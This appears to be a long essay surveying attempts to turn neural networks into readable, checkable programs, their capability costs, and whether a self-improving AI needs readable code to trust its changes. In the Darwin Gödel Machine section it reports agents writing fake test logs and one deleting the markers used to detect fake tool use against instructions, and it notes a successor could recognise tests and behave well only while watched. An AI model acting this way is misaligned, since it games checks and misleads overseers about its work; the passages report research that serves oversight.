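Even the perfect scores were misleading. The counting program should label each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, but given seven 4s, it answered 6 every time. Lee and colleagues found the failure with an automatic solver that searches for inputs on which a program violates its specification. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had 7 as an answer. They then ran a second model of the same design on every allowed input. It failed on 42 of the 335,922 lists, so a randomly chosen list has about a one in 8,000 chance of revealing an error.

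The researchers found the cause by reading the code, added examples with larger counts and retrained the model five times. All five versions then passed on every list, which is the kind of result supporters of readable code hope for. The same approach worked much less well for sorting. After about 30 exploratory retraining runs, only one model sorted every allowed list correctly.

Converting the blends into single choices can also lose much of what the network has learned. At one point in training, an addition model that still used blends got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the Python program extracted from it then got 14.2% right. When training continued and gradually sharpened the choices, the final score was 56.1%. The best addition model in the study reached 76.3%, a poor result for two-digit sums.

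The programs for ranking by frequency were the hardest to understand. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. It correctly counted four 4s and then multiplied this count by learned weights, which took 8.6 points off the score for 3 in second place and only 1.4 off the score for 4, so the program chose 4 again. Every step is visible, but nothing in the code explains why a count of 4s should lower the score for 3 by that amount. The program has 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines of Python. Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes without working out its full method, so a trained network can evidently be turned into code and still be hard to understand.

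The time needed to check such programs grows quickly with input length. For a task related to counting, the solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven, and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours. The researchers instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length, which is possible only when inputs are short.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, obtained proofs for inputs of any length by leaving out the network altogether. They used C-RASP, a small language designed to express what transformers can compute. Its main operation counts how many earlier positions meet some condition. This is enough to recognise properly nested brackets:

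- opens = number of "[" so far
- closes = number of "]" so far
- violation = closes is greater than opens
- accept = there has been no violation, and opens equals closes

The system starts with a random program and makes small changes, mostly keeping those that help it classify more examples correctly or make it simpler. If there is a reference program, the system then uses a model checker, a tool that engineers also use on control software, to try to prove that the new program accepts exactly the same strings. If the proof fails, the checker returns a string that only one of the programs accepts, and the search continues with that string added to the examples. For the nested brackets, the whole process took 21 rounds and a little over a minute.

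With a 300-second limit, the system found a proven equivalent of the reference program for 15 of 18 small formal languages. It succeeded for 11 of the 18 in a harder version of the task, where it had to fit a set of examples and also prove that it accepted nothing outside a looser specification. The system can't learn to tell whether a string contains an even number of a's, because C-RASP can't express this. Ordinary transformers also have trouble learning it. Jiang and colleagues point out that the known translations into C-RASP work only for idealised transformers, so nobody can yet convert a real transformer this way.

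### Programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used language models that others had trained in the usual way. They replaced only part of a model at a time and left the rest running. For each token (a word or word fragment) in a text, an attention head computes how much to draw on each token available to it. These weights form a table with one row per token, and each row adds up to 1. Hayes and colleagues wanted a Python function that could produce this table from the text alone.

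The researchers recorded the tables of each head on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and summarised the strongest links in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a function that might explain the pattern, such as "attend to the previous token" or "attend from a verb to its subject". After testing the function, the researchers showed the model its best and worst predictions and let it try once more. They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, which has about three billion weights. The programs cost about $150 in total, or nine cents per head.

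To measure the fit, they compared each entry A of the head's table with the matching entry  of the program's table:

overlap = (sum of the smaller of A and Â) / (sum of the larger of A and Â).

Suppose a head gives three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of its attention, and a program gives all of its attention to the first token. The smaller of the two values for each token add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. This measure is stricter than the share of attention that the program places where the head does. Because every row adds up to 1, an overlap of 70% corresponds to a share of about 82%.

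Hayes and colleagues report mean overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B in their main text, but 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama in an appendix. Both sets of figures use whichever program in the library best fits each head. For 96% of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's, that program was written for a different head. This suggests that many of the programs describe attention patterns common to many heads and miss what is particular to the head they were written for.

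In a stronger test, Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads whose programs fit best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the children's stories rose by as little as 16% on average across the three models other than BERT. When they deliberately inserted programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose more than tenfold before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

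A small rise in perplexity could also mean that the heads weren't doing much, so the researchers deleted the same heads in the same order. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads did more damage than replacing them with programs at every stage they tested. In TinyLlama, there was no visible difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, deleting heads did about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama.

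The likely reason is that a head has to put all its attention somewhere, even when no token holds useful information. Many heads then put nearly all of it on the first token of the text, where it has little effect. Researchers call these heads attention sinks. "Attend to the first token" is a very easy program to write and fits a sink almost perfectly, so the heads that mattered least were replaced first.

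Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs capture almost the whole role of up to 30–40% of heads, because the models still answered the questions well with that many replaced. The question results don't support this for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, which did about as well when the heads were deleted instead. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that some programs help the models predict text. But the researchers measured perplexity on the same kind of simple stories they used to write the programs, and other text might be harder to fit.

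Each program also replaces only the part of a head that determines which tokens the head attends to. Learned weights still determine what the head copies from those tokens and how it uses that information. In the smallest GPT-2, the weights that determine attention in all the heads make up about 14 million of the model's 124 million, so replacing a quarter of the heads removes under 3% of the model's weights.

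### A proof about closing quotation marks

A program that matches an attention head 80% of the time can't support a proof. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), Somani, an independent researcher, tried for exact agreement on a much narrower task in a model the size of GPT-2. The task covers only whether the model ranks a single or a double quotation mark higher when it has to close a quotation. A companion task compares square and curly brackets in the same way. Both require finding the opening mark and copying its type.

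Somani first changed the model so that a solver could handle its arithmetic. Solvers work well with straight lines and choices between a few cases, but badly with exponentials, square roots and division. He therefore replaced the standard attention formula with sparsemax, which is made of straight-line pieces and often sets attention weights to exactly zero. He also replaced the curved function in the feed-forward layers with LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines. The normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers inside the network, had to change too because they involve dividing by a square root. Replacing them with a straight-line substitute called BandNorm made the model considerably worse. Gradually turning all 25 normalisation steps into fixed scalings, over 5,000 further training steps, made it only slightly worse.

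| Model | Loss | Increase over baseline | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.1340 | – | 23.0 |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | 0.0633 | 24.5 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | 0.0629 | 24.5 |
| The same, without normalisation | 3.2056 | 0.0716 | 24.7 |
| The same, after programs replaced two heads | 3.2414 | 0.1074 | 25.6 |
| BandNorm alone | 3.3180 | 0.1840 | 27.6 |

Sparsemax accounts for almost all of the performance lost through the changes to the architecture. Adding the programs then increased that loss by about half, although they only chose between two kinds of quotation mark.

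#### Looking for a small circuit

Before inserting any programs, Somani looked for circuits already in the model. He kept only the connections that seemed to matter for a task, set the rest to zero and checked whether the remaining circuit still chose correctly. He selected each circuit on one set of prompts and tested it once on a new set. The first bracket circuit was perfect on the selection prompts and got 247 of 256 new ones right. He then added the used prompts to the selection set, and the next circuit got 255 of 256. The third was perfect on 512 new prompts, but it had 340 connections between 158 components, including all 144 attention heads in the model, so he had removed hardly anything.

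The corresponding circuit for quotation marks needed only 17 connections and missed one prompt in 512. Both tasks need the same method, so the difference must come from how this model happened to learn them. An AI examining its own weights might likewise find one simple skill in a few components and a nearly identical one spread over the whole network.

A perfect score also doesn't make a circuit faithful. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that researchers have no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers for comparison. They test their own search method on artificial transformers built around known programs.

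#### Inserting a program

Somani then stopped looking for an exact circuit and built one. He took two heads that mattered for quotation marks and replaced their attention patterns with short programs that use only the tokens and their positions. The programs didn't fit perfectly, so he retrained the whole model to restore the right behaviour, after which it chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts. But deleting both programs changed none of its choices, because the model had learned to close quotations without them.

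Deleting the two heads from the earlier model, before the programs were inserted, left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct. The model already had another route to the answer, and retraining only had to extend it to the remaining 24 prompts. Ordinary retraining also bypassed the inserted programs in a much smaller model with about 8,000 weights. Replacing part of a network with readable code and then retraining the rest could therefore produce code that describes nothing the network relies on, and tests of the network's answers wouldn't reveal this.

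Somani solved this by freezing every weight outside the two heads and training only the weights that carry the programs' output into the rest of the model. Those weights have no effect when the programs are deleted, so this training can't have created a new way around the programs. The old way around them remained, and still gave 1,256 correct choices by itself.

One of the two programs turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections: from the input to the first feed-forward layer, from there to the remaining program, and from the program to the output. With the rest of the model set to zero, Somani proved four things about it for the 1,280 prompts. It always makes the same choice as a simple reference program. Changes to the text that shouldn't matter don't affect the choice. Each connection is necessary for at least some prompts. And small disturbances to the circuit's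 final internal state can't change its choice. The last property has a simple formula, because without normalisation the output depends on that state in a straight line:

safe distance = (lead of the right mark over the wrong one) / (sum of |uᵢ − vᵢ|),

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the output weights that connect the i-th number in the final state to the right and the wrong mark. As long as no number in the state changes by more than the safe distance, the right mark stays ahead. Somani required a distance of 0.01, and the smallest he found was 0.0151. All the checks together took 67 seconds.

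Running the circuit would have been enough to confirm the 1,280 choices. The proof also establishes the claim about disturbances, which covers infinitely many possible states, and uses exact arithmetic instead of rounded decimals. It does not cover other prompts, and Somani gives an example of one on which the circuit fails. He measured the behaviour of the complete model, including its backup route, but his proof covers only the circuit.

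The circuit is also less readable than its three connections suggest. Only the part of the program that determines where to attend is code a person could follow. The first feed-forward layer still consists of nearly five million learned weights. The verifier multiplied them out for each prompt, which didn't require anyone to understand them. Somani compares the circuit's overall shape to one found in weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces most weights to zero, but he doesn't claim that the two work the same way.

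### Copying a whole model

In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) converted all 22 layers of the language model TinyLlama into an explicit format and reassembled them. The reassembled model's perplexity was within 0.0001 of the original's. Each layer came with a certificate that recorded how closely the copy matched the original, and anyone could recompute it. But this "extraction" copied the weights into the new format unchanged, so the result is as hard to read as TinyLlama was.

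The certificates also rest on very little text, four short prompts in one set and ten in another. Andric proved a general theorem about how errors in the copied layers add up:

total error ≤ Σ (error of layer i × L of every later layer),

where the L values of the later layers are multiplied together, and L is the most by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. For the five layers he examined, the best available values of L were between about 160,000 and 600,000. If the others are similar, the theorem allows an error in the first layer to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰ by the last. The largest error he actually measured anywhere was about 2. The theorem is valid, but it would give a useful guarantee only with much tighter values of L.

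### The layers that hold the facts

Hayes and colleagues believed in June 2026 that theirs were the first such programs to scale to modern language models, and they list a complete symbolic description of a model as a goal for later work. None of these experiments turned a whole capable model into readable code. The largest model, Llama-3B, is small by the standards of 2026, and even there the programs only set the attention patterns of some of the heads.

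Researchers have worked least on the feed-forward layers. In the smallest GPT-2, they contain about 57 million of the 124 million weights, and researchers think they store much of a model's knowledge. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in GPT models by editing these layers. Hayes and colleagues left the feed-forward layers unchanged, and Somani's circuit uses one that Somani did not explain.

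The feed-forward layers in Transformer Programs are readable lookup tables, but the tables stay small only because each one reads very few variables. A table for two variables, each with eight possible values, needs 64 rows. A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 reads 768 numbers, and even if each could take only two values, a full table would need about 10²³¹ rows. Lee and colleagues met the same problem on a small scale when they hand-wrote a correct program for ranking by frequency. Their table grows roughly as Nⱽ, where N is the length of the list and V is the number of different values. For lists of 8 with 6 values, it has about 260,000 entries, and doubling both numbers increases that to around 280 trillion.

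A readable version of such a layer would therefore have to be much more compact than a full table. Whether a compact version exists depends on how independent the layer's facts are of each other, and programs that predict attention patterns provide no evidence about that.

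## What a checkable design costs in capability

Rebuilding a system in readable form avoids having to translate its feed-forward layers, but the new system must still store what those layers stored. As a result, it may need more computation to train and run, perform worse than an opaque system that uses the same computation, or require more work from the people who design, label and check it.

Developers can partly make up for a design's lost performance by training with more computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained ordinary language models of several sizes for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) and found that the best achievable loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.06, where C is the amount of training computation. By that formula, a model trained with a tenth of the computation has a loss about 15% higher. So if a readable design needs ten times as much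 computation to match an opaque one, developers who can't use that much will end up with a model whose loss is about 15% higher.

### Why opacity may be efficient

Most neurons in a trained network respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern of activity across several neurons and reusing those neurons in other patterns. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed the idea in 2022 with toy models.

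Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way. The activity of the two neurons can be drawn as a point on a plane, and each concept as an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To read off a concept, the network measures how far the activity extends along that concept's arrow and treats negative results as zero. If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network still identifies the right concepts, but at half strength. It fails completely only when all three are present, because the arrows cancel out. If each concept independently appears in one input in 100, two or more appear together in only about three inputs in 10,000, so the network uses one fewer neuron and its readings are still almost always exact.

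The saving from sharing neurons among concepts grows with the layer's size, because a layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons. But nobody can tell what one neuron's activity means without looking at the others. A layer with one neuron per concept would be easier to read, but nearly all of its neurons would be idle at any moment.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this trade-off in five-layer models trained on TinyStories. Each feed-forward layer in their readable model has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active ones pass anything on. An ordinary model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer. To compare readability, the researchers had a language model describe what a neuron responds to, then use that description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new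 examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the readable model and 60.5% for the ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also trained an ordinary layer to imitate a readable one, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the readable layer's neurons. This is good evidence that compression produces superposition, at least in a small model of simple text.

The readable layers have eight times as many neurons as the ordinary ones, but they need only about four times as many multiplications if the program skips inactive neurons. The model must calculate the activity of all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, and can then ignore the rest. Korznikov and colleagues also found that when the number of active neurons is cut from 64 to eight, layers need to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. They suggest that highly sparse models may not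 have to give up performance.

However, these models are only partly readable. A person can see that a neuron responds to loud noises, but the neuron computes its response from 256 numbers, each multiplied by a learned weight, and nothing makes those weights easy to follow.

### One weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections as well. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They began with ordinary matrices and gradually tightened the limit, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

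To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model had to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it had to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. For each task, they used a pruning program to search for the smallest circuit that could still reach a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% on the right answer) with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code equally well.

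The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A much later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Every node is a single neuron or channel, whereas one node in Somani's circuit for a similar task was a whole unexplained layer.

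Gao and colleagues understood the bracket circuit well enough to predict one of the model's mistakes. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, which roughly measures how deeply the lists are nested. The average falls in a long list, so the researchers expected the model to close some long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. But the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task. They spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

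### Why multiplying by zero is expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable capability. This is because current chips are fast only when they perform every multiplication, including the multiplications by zero that a program could skip.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its matrix units and about 60 trillion in all its other units. The matrix units get their speed by copying whole blocks of neighbouring numbers from memory and multiplying them together. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block of 32,768 weights (128 by 256) will contain about 33 of them and will almost never be empty. The chip then has to process nearly every block, and 99.9% of the work is multiplication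 by zero.

A program can instead fetch the nonzero weights one by one and use the slower units. Gao and colleagues found this worthwhile only when fewer than about 1% of the weights were nonzero. Nvidia's chips can also skip some zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

Training also takes extra computation and memory. A weight that is zero now might become one of the largest after the next step, so the training program calculates a derivative for every weight, including the zeros. It also stores running averages for each one.

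Gao and colleagues think they could recover some of the lost efficiency. Many neurons in their models stop responding to any input, and better ways to restart them would make training more efficient. So would a better search for which connections to keep. They also left some faster routines out of their training code because the changes needed to add them would have slowed down their experiments. They could also combine sparse weights with a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token.

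Gao and colleagues don't expect these savings to close the gap. A chip built for sparse matrices would need wiring to carry any weight to any multiplier, which takes up space that a chip for dense matrices can use for more multipliers. They conclude that training a frontier model this way will be infeasible. In a short comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that the method guarantees clean connections but at "a terrible cost".

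The researchers have also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists both this problem and the extra computation as still unsolved. However, when Gao and colleagues made a model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and its circuits became smaller. Given superposition, one would expect both improvements from the extra space.

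Gao's team proposes building a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, rather than replacing frontier models. Its forum post, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, suggests that researchers might learn from such a model how these systems think in general. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds two ways around the extra compute that sparse models need: finding more efficient training methods, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. For the second approach, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. Another test, about when a line of code should end in a colon,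 worked less well.

### Readable circuits that mislead

A researcher who repeated the main experiment with simple English stories found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but these circuits could be unfaithful. In one test, the pruning program had to find a circuit for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task, continuing with "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. Nobody had trained the model to do the nonsense task, and the pruning program had created the behaviour by selectively removing parts of the model.

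Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the first name, or from the second by choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people were the same sex, so it can't have relied mainly on the second method. But many of the 77 circuits that did well on the original examples got nearly every same-sex sentence wrong. Anyone who read one of those circuits would have understood it easily but drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

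These failures come from pruning, and a better search might find faithful circuits in the same sparse weights. The replication also replaced deleted activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average, which may be safer. But Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their own circuits fail a stricter test, in which researchers swap activations that supposedly mean the same thing. It is unclear how much of the sixteenfold difference would remain if someone repeated the comparison with circuits that pass such a test.

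Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single nonzero weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and if restoring the weight everywhere else instead recovered no more than 25%.

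| Model | Weights that passed on one new set of text | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. When a rule does pass, we learn only when a weight matters, not what it does.

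### Measurements on larger models

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier estimate of what readable features leave out. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe GPT-4's activity at one point in the model. For each token, the autoencoder uses only a few of its 16 million features to approximate the original activity. When the researchers put this approximation back into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

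The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the result with deleting the activity altogether. Losing the last 2% was therefore equivalent to undoing most of GPT-4's training. The test replaced the activity at only one point in the network, so a description of every layer would probably lose more. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a better autoencoder might lose less, but the experiment shows how much performance can depend on details that a nearly complete description omits.

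In 2026 the company Guide Labs claimed a much lower cost for Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, which Madsen and colleagues describe. Just before the output layer, the model rewrites its internal state h as

h = (known concepts) + (unknown concepts) + (remainder).

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that an automated system labelled in the training text. The model learns about three times as many unknown concepts without labels. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score for each possible next token splits exactly into contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and a remainder. According to Guide Labs, the known and unknown concepts together account for 88% of the total contribution. The developers tried removing the remainder, but the model lost so much capability that they kept the remainder in.

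Guide Labs also says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its published scores roughly support this. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while the six comparison models average 57.8. It beats LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but is nearly 16 points behind OLMo 2 7B. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to Steerling-8B's interpretable design.

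Madsen and colleagues provide better evidence by training smaller models with and without the concept parts. They report that these parts reduce capability by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. But the concept library takes up about 89% of the weights in a 10-million-weight model and only 4% in Steerling-8B. They acknowledge that this handicaps the smallest readable models and makes the design appear to improve faster with size than it probably does.

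Steerling-8B's design gives up little capability, but it also reveals much less than sparse weights do. The concept parts show which concepts contributed to a word, but the transformer that determines which concepts are present is as opaque as any other. If the model gives bad medical advice, a developer can see that a concept such as "dosage" raised the score of a wrong number, and can turn that concept down, but can't see how the model arrived at the number.

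### Where simple models and ordinary code do as well

Some researchers deny that readable models have to be worse at all. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that when data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, simple models often predict as well as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. A program that searches for short lists of rules found one that was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant

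- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

Rudin also gave a general reason to expect such results. For many problems, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, and a set that large is likely to include a simple one. This is most plausible when the data limit how accurate any model can be. Age and criminal record don't determine what a person will do next, so COMPAS and the short list are both right only about two-thirds of the time, and a more complicated model could do little better.

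Someone also chose the table's columns, such as age and prior offences, so each had a clear meaning before any learning began. A language model starts with text and has to learn its own features, perhaps millions of them, most of which matter only occasionally. Superposition helps most under these conditions, so good results on court records don't suggest that a language model could be made readable with little loss of capability.

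Moving exact tasks into ordinary code, as with the invoices, makes a system more capable as well as more readable. A processor adds two 64-bit whole numbers in one instruction, while the smallest GPT-2 does roughly 250 million arithmetic operations for every token it generates. A checkable design loses capability only on judgements for which nobody knows a rule.

### What cheap expert labour would change

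An advanced AI that could run many copies of itself would finish the engineering much faster than human researchers. If each circuit took a researcher one day, explaining a million circuits like those that Gao and colleagues studied would take about 4,000 person-years. Ten thousand copies of an AI working around the clock at a researcher's pace would finish in about five weeks. Rudin warned that interpretable models can take a great deal of expertise to build, but an AI would have that expertise. Running the copies would still require chips and computing time.

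The copies could also reduce the other drawbacks by writing the sparse training routines that OpenAI's researchers had no time for, or by designing chips that waste less computation on zeros. They could look for more restrictions that improve performance, as convolution does. Nobody knows how far the present factor of 100 to 1,000 would fall.

But if dense networks are efficient because of superposition, even an expert designer couldn't eliminate all of the extra compute a readable network needs, because keeping concepts separate takes more neurons than letting them overlap. The AI would train a readable successor only once, but the successor would need the extra compute every time it ran. If it needed 100 times as much compute as the opaque system, a data centre that could run a million copies of the opaque system could run only 10,000 copies of an equally capable readable one.

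An AI could limit this cost by making only the parts that choose its actions readable, if it could separate them from its general knowledge. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar approach for people, who could train a sparse model to explain a dense one only on a narrow range of behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests.

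## Whether an AI needs readable code to trust its own changes

A readable successor would need extra computation for as long as it ran, so an AI would build one only if readability brought some benefit. In the older view, that benefit is trust, because an AI that can prove things about its code can change itself many times without losing its goals. That motive weakens if an AI can get enough trust from tests, from inspecting a successor's weights directly, or from proofs about an ordinary trained network.

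### Testing each change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only after proving that it will help. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia built a system that replaces the proof with a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the paper describing the system, calls the demand for proof impractical.

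The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, each of which is a language model inside a scaffold written in Python. It works in rounds:

1. The system picks an agent from the archive, and it doesn't have to pick the best one.
2. That agent reads the code of its own scaffold and changes it, for example by adding a better tool for viewing files.
3. The changed agent tries to solve the programming tasks in the benchmark.
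4. The new agent joins the archive, and later rounds can start from it.

The archive matters because some ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents but introduced features that helped several versions later. The system did worse when tested without the archive. It also did worse when the agents that made the changes could not themselves improve.

On SWE-bench, where an agent must fix real problems reported in public software projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new scaffolds checked their own patches, generated several solutions and ranked them, and recorded what had already failed. A scaffold developed with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped when the researchers swapped in a different model. All of the gain came from the scaffold, because the researchers never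 changed the weights of the model inside it.

SWE-bench has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Memorised answers alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 20% to 50% when the model stays the same, though a better scaffold might help a model use what it has memorised. Faulty tests are a bigger worry for self-improvement, because selecting agents by their scores on these tests favours agents that share the tests' mistakes.

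The agents also cheated. One was supposed to test its code, but instead wrote a fake log that showed the tests passing. It later read the log and took it as evidence that its changes worked. The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem, and scored agents on how often they pretended to use tools. Many of its solutions worked, but one got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect fake tool use, which the researchers had told it not to do. They caught this because they could read a record of every change to the code. They would have learned much less from a record of changes to weights.

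The agent changed the standard the researchers judged it by when it deleted the markers. Chen and colleagues regard this kind of case, where a system rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review, as the most consequential in their survey, but they found very little work on it. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study improvement against a fixed, outside evaluator. Chen and colleagues also observe that systems have improved most where the evaluator was strongest, as in mathematics and code.

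An AI that wanted to keep its goals could take precautions against such cheating, for instance by running the detector on a machine that its successor can't reach. It could also test a successor far more thoroughly than an employer can test a job applicant, by putting the same copy through a million invented situations and erasing its memory after each one. But a more capable successor ought to give some different answers, and the AI would have to decide whether each difference came from better judgement or from different goals. Tests can also miss rare failures, and a successor that recognised the tests could give the expected answers until they were over.

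### What AI changes in AI development

AI companies already rely on tests and human review when their models help build new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Some of that work concerns training. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how much the original code could be improved, and that real training runs would not speed up as much.

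Claude also runs experiments. One from April 2026 tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which bears directly on an AI's trust in its successor. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. If the two scores had been 60% and 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

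A method like this could let an AI shape a more capable successor without reading its weights. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment also measured how well the strong model did its tasks, but a model can do a task well and still have goals its supervisor doesn't share.

Review by other models also misses bugs. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. After testing the reviewer on old changes, the company estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. People still choose most of the research directions. In 129 cases where a researcher had made a poor choice, a judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Where the researcher's choice was good, Claude models did better only about 20%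 of the time.

Claude writes ordinary, readable code, but that code produces another trained network, so none of this work moves away from learned weights. Anthropic says that all current frontier models use the Transformer architecture, and mentions replacing it only as something that might be needed if progress stalls.

### Reading and writing weights directly

An AI that could read weights as easily as text wouldn't have to turn them into code before checking them. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported early signs of this ability in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, could read, write and repair the weights of small networks.

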